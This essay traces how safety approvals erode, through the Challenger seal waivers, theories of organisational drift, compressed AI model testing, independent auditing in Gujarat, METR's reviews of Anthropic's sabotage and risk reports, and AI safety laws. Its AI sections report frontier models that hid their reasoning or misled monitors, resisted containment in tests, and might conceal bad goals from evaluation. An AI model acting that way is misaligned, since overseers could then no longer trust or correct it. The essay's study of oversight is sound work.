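*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for their monitors. Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to keep such models internal or stop training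 new ones.

Researchers and employees who knew what a release would involve also told Axios that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

The sources were anonymous and may not be typical of the two companies' staff, since worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. But they had a much better view of the unreleased models than any outsider, and the companies did not dispute that the problem was hard. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The same spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a fair objection to the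 employees who would settle for that.

The report shows that some people with access to the evidence did not trust those with the authority to act on it, but it does not show that executives had overruled anyone about a particular release. To test whether that distrust is justified, the companies could ask each adviser for a written yes or no before every major release and publish the count with the system card. Advisers would need to vote without their managers seeing their answers, or the votes would soon become unanimous.

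## How waivers, deadlines and uneventful passes loosen a gate

Even a conscientious signer can come to approve things she would have refused a year earlier. At the dosing company, the manager granted a waiver for one failing test. The software went out and no nurse reported a problem. If the test fails again before the next release, the engineers can say that the last version had the same failure and did no harm, which makes the second waiver easier to grant than the first. By the fourth release, the team may call the test a "known failure" and stop asking for waivers.

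A gate loosens when someone accepts a breach, nothing bad happens, and the accepted case becomes the standard for judging the next one. The Nimrod team accepted its open hazards within one approval process, but NASA came to accept a faulty seal over more than eight years.

### The seals on the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets had failed. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, traced the joint's history at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters.

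In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure, although its designers had expected it to close. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol didn't expect the movement to cause significant problems, and the basic design didn't change.

Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to reach the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches, and nobody raised this at the top-level review for the next flight. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test, so NASA kept flying. The design had allowed no burning, but NASA now accepted some, with a margin of about 5 per cent.

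In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, gas got past the primary rings in several joints and heated a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol judged this "not desirable" but "acceptable". Its 18-page briefing named low temperature as a factor, but the single chart presented at the top-level review left temperature out. On a flight that April, erosion far exceeded the calculated maximum. One primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches to the gas, and its backup also began to erode.

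### Six waivers in a row

A NASA rule required systems like this one to survive a failure. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the pressure rose, so the joint broke the rule. NASA waived the rule the following March, a week before the next launch. Two officials said this was to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed the waiver denied it. Managers kept citing the backup ring as a reason to fly.

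After engineers found the damage from the April 1985 flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which barred the shuttle from flying until the problem was resolved or explained well enough to rule out a repeat. Mulloy could also waive the constraint, and he did so for six flights in a row. The Commission found that three senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

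In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo requesting closure of the seal problem, although the company was still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he had rejected the request but that staff had mistakenly recorded the problem as closed, so the constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review.

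### The call the night before

Rubber stiffens in the cold and takes longer to fill a gap. In Thiokol's bench tests, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F.

On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not quantify the danger when NASA asked him to. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules.

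Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching. The Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that on that night, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't. Reversing the burden of proof changed the result, because under the usual rule the same inconclusive evidence would have been a reason to wait.

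The evidence was also better than the people on the call realised. They had looked for a link with temperature only among the flights with damaged rings. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the seven damaged flights would have included all four of the coldest only about 1 time in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because it uses a dividing line chosen after the accident, but Boisjoly could have cited it.

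### What 24 successful flights can prove

Mulloy's 24 flights sound like strong evidence. Suppose that every flight has the same independent probability *p* of losing the shuttle. The chance of 24 flights without a loss is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. The highest risk that fits this record reasonably well is usually taken as the one that would produce it 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

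The 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is therefore about 12 per cent per flight. Dividing three by the number of clean passes gives a quick approximation, here 12.5 per cent.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, found that working engineers tended to put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers tended to put it at about 1 in 100,000. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

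Twenty-four clean flights were weak evidence for choosing between these estimates. The chance of such a record was 79 per cent if the engineers were right and almost 100 per cent if the managers were. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should afterwards have given the managers only a 56 per cent chance of being right. It would take about 300 clean flights to bring the upper bound on the risk down to 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to bring it down to 1 in 100,000. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight was much more informative, and the same person should then have favoured the engineers by nearly 800 to 1. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

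The record of other rockets was a better guide. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

Several of the 24 flights had also come back with burnt seals, so they were not really clean passes. Gas had burned the seals to only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its engineers did not design it to crack, so it has no safety factor.

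He found that the rules for the shuttle's main engines had loosened in a similar way. NASA originally wanted two sample engines to run for twice as long as the time it was certifying. It later applied the rule to parts, and when cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds instead of half that. NASA then argued that only a complete fracture counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

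### Normalisation of deviance

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, began studying the Challenger disaster because she wanted a case of organisational misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the Commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind after reading the original documents. She told Times Higher Education that the supposed violations were consistent with NASA's rules.

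Vaughan's explanation, in a 1996 book, was the normalisation of deviance. People in an organisation accept unexpected results, and each acceptance becomes a basis for the next, until they sincerely see such results as normal. In a later chapter, published in a NASA (2006) volume on the history of spaceflight, she described how the warnings came to seem less serious. Some were mixed, because an undamaged flight often followed a damaged one and engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some seemed weak, because the conditions looked too unusual to recur. Others became routine through repetition. NASA's formal reviews did not correct this, because the reviewers depended on the same engineers for information.

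Unlike a story about reckless managers, Vaughan's account explains why the engineers themselves kept recommending flights until January 1986. But she probably goes too far if she means that nobody broke an important rule. The Commission found that NASA required launch constraints to be reported to the next level of management, and that Marshall had not reported this one. Following the rules is also a poor defence when waivers are allowed, because an organisation can waive its own standard and still comply on paper.

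In 2003 another shuttle, Columbia, broke apart on its return after foam from its fuel tank had struck its wing. Foam had hit shuttles since the first flight, and NASA treated the damage as a maintenance problem. Once again, engineers who worried about the strike had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The accident fits Vaughan's theory closely, but it is not an independent test, because she worked for the investigation board and wrote most of its chapter on the history behind the accident.

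### Pressure, local habits and hindsight

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave more weight to everyday pressure and considered how to model work under it. In his model, as summarised in Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, an organisation works in a space bounded by bankruptcy, staff overload and accidents. Managers push away from bankruptcy and workers from overload, so many small adjustments together move the work towards an accident.

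Scott Snook, an American army officer, used the term "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire* (2000) to explain how two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The written rules required fighters to sweep the area before other aircraft entered, but the helicopters had long gone in without waiting. They also used a different radio frequency and identification code from the ones the fighter pilots expected. Each group had habits that worked for its own job and assumed that the others were still following the plan.

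These explanations predict different patterns of drift. If Vaughan is right, the official limits should widen after each surprise, and the files should contain a written justification for each change. Rasmussen's account predicts drift even without surprises, and faster drift when budgets or schedules tighten. In Snook's account, the written rule stays the same while practice moves away from it, and the danger comes when groups that have drifted separately must suddenly work together. An auditor could find Vaughan's kind of drift by reading old approvals, but would have to watch people at work to find Snook's.

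Vaughan's account fits the seals best, since NASA wrote down nearly every new limit. Rasmussen's account adds a reason why nobody stopped to redesign the joint. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift he described in a computer simulation, which shows that his idea is internally consistent but not how often real organisations behave this way.

Hindsight weakens all three theories, because researchers usually look for drift after an accident, and nearly every organisation has accepted exceptions that they could then find. Vaughan warned against this. Every shuttle flight had anomalies, and NASA did stop flying to fix some problems, such as a cracked fuel duct. Nobody has counted the organisations that relaxed a rule just as often and were right to do so. The theories therefore describe one way organisations fail much better than they predict which organisations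 will fail. Hindsight is less of a problem for the judgement on Challenger, because Boisjoly warned in July 1985, six months before the accident, that a seal failure could kill the crew.

Rasmussen's theory may be the least affected, because researchers can test it without waiting for an accident. They could follow several teams through a busy season and check whether those with the tightest deadlines grant more waivers.

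### Deadlines for testing AI models

Feynman concluded that when engineers could not keep up with the launch schedule, NASA altered its criteria so it could still certify flights in time. A company can also keep its criteria but shorten the tests.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that a week had been enough to complete them, but that the schedule had been tight and OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

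A week of tests may have been enough for that model, and the report doesn't show that OpenAI missed a danger. The fixed date is more worrying, because a team that gets an unclear result on the fifth day has to ask for a delay, which puts it in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3, a later reasoning model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

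Automation can make up for much of the testing time lost to a shorter deadline, but not all of it. Suppose that testers take 60 days on average to find a dangerous ability, with the same chance of finding it each day until they do. They would find it 95 per cent of the time in six months but only 11 per cent of the time in a week. If automation let them do ten times as much each day, they would find it within a week 69 per cent of the time. Automation also helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

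The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which left hardly any time to study a surprising result and try again, and Anthropic's staff were also short of time when they tested Claude Opus 4.6. But OpenAI's simulation of everyday work on Astra was far larger than a few outside testers could have managed by hand.

Outside testers therefore had less time by 2025 than they had for GPT-4. It is hard to tell whether the time shrank further in 2026, because companies rarely publish how many days each group had with the final model. They could easily add the number of days to the system card. Without that information, a short test that precedes an uneventful release can become the norm. Ten releases without a catastrophe would rule out only risks above about 26 per cent per release, by the same calculation as for the shuttle.

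### Waivers that get harder to renew

Making every waiver expire offers some protection, but not enough if the same person can keep granting new ones. When the dosing company's waiver reached its date, the hospital could have gone back to the previous version unless someone renewed the waiver. Expiry alone would not have helped NASA, because Mulloy's waivers already covered only one flight each and he kept granting them.

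Waivers should therefore get harder to renew. The person who granted the first waiver could renew it once, and then the decision would go to someone more senior who had not approved the earlier ones. Under this rule, the constraint on the seals would have reached Mulloy's superiors by the third flight. They might have waived it too, but they would at least have known it existed.

A company could also publish how many waivers are in force, how old they are and how often it has renewed them. The count would have to include every result outside the original limit, whatever the team called it. xAI did not describe its exemption for a coding model as a waiver, and NASA's booster managers did not log seal erosion as an anomaly, so a count based on the teams' own labels would have missed both. A count of zero is not necessarily reassuring, because a company that reports ten waivers may just be more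 honest than one that reports none.

Another safeguard is to require fresh approval against the original standard, perhaps once a year, from someone who granted none of the exceptions. If a team loosens a limit by 20 per cent five times, the final limit is about 2.5 times the first, but a reviewer who compares each limit only with the previous one sees a change of 20 per cent. For the shuttle's seals, this would have meant judging them against a standard that allowed no erosion.

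The original standard may be too strict. Feynman noted that the Federal Aviation Administration was considering whether to allow for the time a cracked turbine blade can safely keep running, but only with careful analysis, known models and thoroughly tested materials. An organisation that wants to relax a limit should likewise have to explain why the old one was wrong, and a run of uneventful passes should not be enough. It should also make the decision when no release is waiting. Thiokol had its bench results by June 1985, and if NASA had used them to set a minimum temperature that summer, Mulloy could not have objected the following January that the rule was new.

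## Outside checkers and laws

An organisation that keeps approving its own exceptions can ask an outsider to review them. The outsider's value depends on whether she catches faults that insiders miss and whether she is free to report them.

### When two reviewers miss the same faults

Suppose that two reviewers of the dosing software each miss 20 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). But reviewers who trained together or read the same two-page summary tend to miss the same things. If each misses a share *m* of faults and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

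*m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*)

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss a problem 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 per cent, of the time, three times the 4 per cent for independent reviewers. With a correlation of 1, both miss the same 20 per cent and the second reviewer adds nothing. QinetiQ came close to this when it approved the Nimrod's safety case relying on what BAE Systems had told it.

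An outsider can therefore be worth having even if she knows less than the people inside. If the first reviewer missed 20 per cent of faults and the outsider missed 60 per cent, but her misses were independent of his, the two together would miss 12 per cent (0.2 × 0.6). That is the same result as adding a colleague who missed only 20 per cent but shared some of the first reviewer's blind spots. But an outsider who missed 95 per cent would bring the total down only from 20 to 19 per cent.

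### Standards that require distance

Some engineering standards require more independence as the possible harm gets worse. ISO 26262, the international standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles, sorts hazards into four levels, A to D, according to how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. At level C, somebody from a different team must assess whether the system is safe. At level D, which often covers brakes and steering, the assessor must come from a different department or organisation with separate management and resources, and must have no authority to release the product.

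The standard is strictest about the analysis that sets the level. Someone with the highest degree of independence must review that analysis, even if the hazard is judged minor. This is a sensible use of an outsider's time, because a mistake there weakens every later check. Under this rule, someone outside the team at the dosing company would have read the forms for minor changes.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, lists 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and requires independence for 30 of them. For software whose failure would be minor, it requires independence for 2 of 26. Independence usually means only that someone other than the author does the checking. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, calls for an assessor from a separate organisation at its highest level.

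These standards specify how separate a reviewer must be from the author more precisely than they can specify how free the reviewer must be to disagree. A reviewer from another department of the same carmaker can meet even ISO 26262's strictest independence requirement, although both departments report to the same chief executive.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a company hires its own outside checker comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The state's pollution regulator could revoke auditors' certificates for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

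Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all privately agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Taking and analysing all the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, they made four changes over two years:

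1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the cost of doing the work properly.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

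Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that readings met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract the least attention. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the same audit firms working under both systems at once. These firms could evidently measure pollution, and they reported it more truthfully when the plant did not choose and pay them.

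About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. More honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if nobody had punished the plants that failed them.

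The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got them all together. Some weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. For example, higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and with re-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to want to be known as lenient. The results also come from one state and one kind of audit, in which auditors measure a number and compare it with a legal limit.

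### Independence and knowledge

DORA's surveys found no sign that approval by an outside board reduced failed software changes. This is consistent with the result from Gujarat, despite the apparent contradiction, if a checker has to notice a fault and then report it. A checker who notices a share *k* of the faults and reports a share *h* of those she notices will catch a share *k* × *h* of all faults.

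Gujarat's auditors knew enough but had too little reason to report what they knew. Members of a software board have the opposite problem, because they are free to object but usually see only a written request. Suppose a colleague on the dosing team would notice 60 per cent of faults but report only half of those before a deadline, or 30 per cent of all faults. If a board member would notice 5 per cent and report them all, moving the decision to the board would cut the share reported from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. Freeing the colleague from the deadline would raise it to 60 per cent.

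An organisation should therefore find out whether it lacks independent checkers or well-informed ones before it brings in an outsider. A frontier AI company may lack both, since employees have reasons to want a release and outsiders see only what the company shows them. METR's work with Anthropic shows what happens as a company lets an outsider see more.

### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

In October 2025 Anthropic published its first report on whether its models might sabotage the work people gave them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of such sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic produced the report as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose, and released METR's review with it.

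METR had started work that August. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the unredacted report, an internal review by an Anthropic team that looks for weaknesses, and samples of test data. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for reasoning about misbehaviour. A model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn only to stop writing them down.

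Anthropic first answered that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is the clearest benefit of the whole series of reviews, because Anthropic discovered its mistake about its own model only when an outsider asked a precise question.

METR had no way to check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into the newer models. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts agreed. It managed to interview only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. For many other claims, METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith.

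An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues, 6 of them significant. The published version listed 12, 3 of them significant. The list was shorter partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR agreed that the risk was very low.

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR the report on 11 February. METR asked more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of its criticisms, and Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March. The revision led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommended the first review, so that readers could see how good the report was before an outsider corrected it.

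METR withdrew certain objections because of answers it received in private correspondence, which the report does not reflect. It also learned that an Anthropic test of how well the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

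METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It was reasonable to use this evidence, but part of the case for the release being safe then came from the release itself, and a review done beforehand could not have relied on it.

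In May, METR reviewed the staff survey on automated research and again relied on the model's record in public use, which by then covered months. The review did not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already announced.

Anthropic could veto publication of both these reviews. It did not use the veto, and the only redaction was a sentence that METR reworded to reveal less about how the models' training had changed. But an outside reviewer who knows that the company can suppress a review may soften it in advance, and readers cannot tell whether this has happened. METR said it wanted future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details without being able to block the whole review.

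### Four companies at once

METR had already obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI systems that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies had no right to approve the report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval.

Studying several companies also makes a reviewer less dependent on any one of them. If METR sees the monitoring at four companies, it can tell when one company's monitoring is unusually weak. A company that refuses to answer a question also looks worse if the other three have answered it. But the companies took part voluntarily, so one with something serious to hide could have declined to join. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

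### From reading a report to working inside

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

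Five days later METR published a review under the older terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could still have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

It was nevertheless METR's harshest review of the company's reasoning about misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring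 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a check by an AI model, in a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". An AI model can find gaps in an argument quickly and cheaply, but this argument was about whether models much like the reviewer might be untrustworthy. If they were, the reviewer might have the same fault, and its errors could be very highly correlated with theirs.

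METR's most thorough assessment came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report, says that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused most of the increase.

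METR used this access to review Anthropic's earlier judgement about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement mattered much more than a flaw in a survey, because crossing the threshold is meant to prompt Anthropic to take more care. The review also came almost four months late. Anthropic's experts had made their judgement in the summer, when an outside review could have affected what the company did next.

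With greater access, METR's reviewers learned far more in 2026 than in 2025, but they could show readers a smaller share of what persuaded them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In 2025, Anthropic had redacted only a few technical details.

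This is probably a good exchange if readers trust METR. Such redactions are hard to avoid, because the best evidence about how fast a company is improving its models is also what its rivals most want to know. A second evaluator with the same access could reduce the need for trust by confirming METR's conclusions without publishing the evidence.

### How independent is METR?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority there that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

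The changes in Gujarat are a useful test of these objections.

| What changed in Gujarat | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| A neutral body assigned the auditor | Anthropic chose METR and agreed the subject and timing |
| The auditor's fee did not come from the plant | METR took no payment for its November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models |
| Others repeated some of the measurements | Nobody with similar access has published a check of METR's work |
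| Auditors earned more for accuracy | METR's reputation depends on accuracy, but it has no direct reward |

METR's independence from Anthropic is strongest on finances. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, which rules out the most obvious conflict of interest in Gujarat. But METR depends on Anthropic for access. An evaluator that loses access to a leading company can no longer do its most important work, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

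METR's published reviews are evidence that social ties have not made it lenient. It has said publicly that a survey was miscounted, that a risk report was inadequate and that a threshold may have been crossed. Still, readers cannot see any criticisms that METR left out, and every review so far has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low.

Gyges makes a stronger argument about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and British supervisors fined TSB millions of pounds after its failed move to a new computer system. METR can ask questions and publish what its agreement allows, but it cannot delay a model, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. The objection about staff also has some merit, since two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about half a year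 of one person's work, and the company's models change every few months.

### What the law requires

Laws could give outside checkers the authority they lack, but current laws mostly enforce the companies' own rules. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended and now closely follows SB 53, is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell the most capable models there, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

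| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company must publish one and review it every year | Much the same | Signatories write one, send it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where necessary |
| Following it | Compulsory | Compulsory | Signatories commit to it |
| Outside evaluation | Not compulsory; the company must describe how it uses outsiders and report how far it involved them | Much the same | Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions |
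| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU can impose much larger fines than SB 53 allows. For the smallest company that SB 53's main duties cover, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million, or 3 per cent of that turnover.

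The EU's code also goes furthest on outside evaluation, but it lets the company choose the evaluator. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. Both exceptions are reasonable but could become routine. A company deciding whether its new model is similar to an old one faces the same temptation Google did with Deep Think.

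The AI Act itself gives the European Commission stronger powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and in serious cases order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Of the arrangements described here for AI companies, only this one lets someone other than the company choose the checker and act on the result.

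New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The ban would have set a pass mark in law, although a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines.

Regulators had apparently announced no fines under any of these laws by early December 2026. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and the Commission's powers were four months old. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the Midas Project had publicly accused OpenAI of breaking it over GPT-5.3-Codex. That dispute shows how awkward such a law can be to enforce, because California's attorney general would first have to decide what the disputed sentence in OpenAI's own framework meant. Courts often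 read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a law could apply the same rule to safety frameworks, which would give companies a good reason to write them clearly.

### Do these laws reward weaker rules?

A company can reduce its legal risk under SB 53 by promising less. OpenAI could face an accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex because its framework had a specific requirement for internal use. A rival whose framework promised only "appropriate measures" would have been almost impossible to accuse. The law requires a framework to address certain subjects, including the risks of using models internally, but it does not set how strict the commitments must be. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

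Anthropic responded to SB 53 by writing a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets the law. Its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a charge by Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker alternative of this kind, and that the document has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. OpenAI wrote a separate document for regulators in May 2026.

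Calvin's complaint matters because readers of a strict policy may assume that the law enforces it. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in its voluntary policy, the state could not fine it for breaking its compliance framework. The company might still face a penalty if it had made a misleading public statement about its risks, which SB 53 separately forbids.

The case for two documents is stronger than Amodei's short answer suggests. If every goal in a policy became a legal duty, Anthropic's lawyers would probably remove the ambitious ones, and the public could no longer hold the company to them. A modest set of enforceable rules alongside demanding public goals may be better than a single cautious document, but only if at least one of the rules could stop the company. According to Calvin, no such rule covers models kept inside the company, where several of the 2026 incidents began.

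The fines are too small to explain much of this caution. If a company thought it had a 10 per cent chance each year of accidentally breaking a particular promise, its expected fine would be at most $100,000 a year. A public finding that it had broken the law would hurt more, particularly for a company that markets itself as careful.

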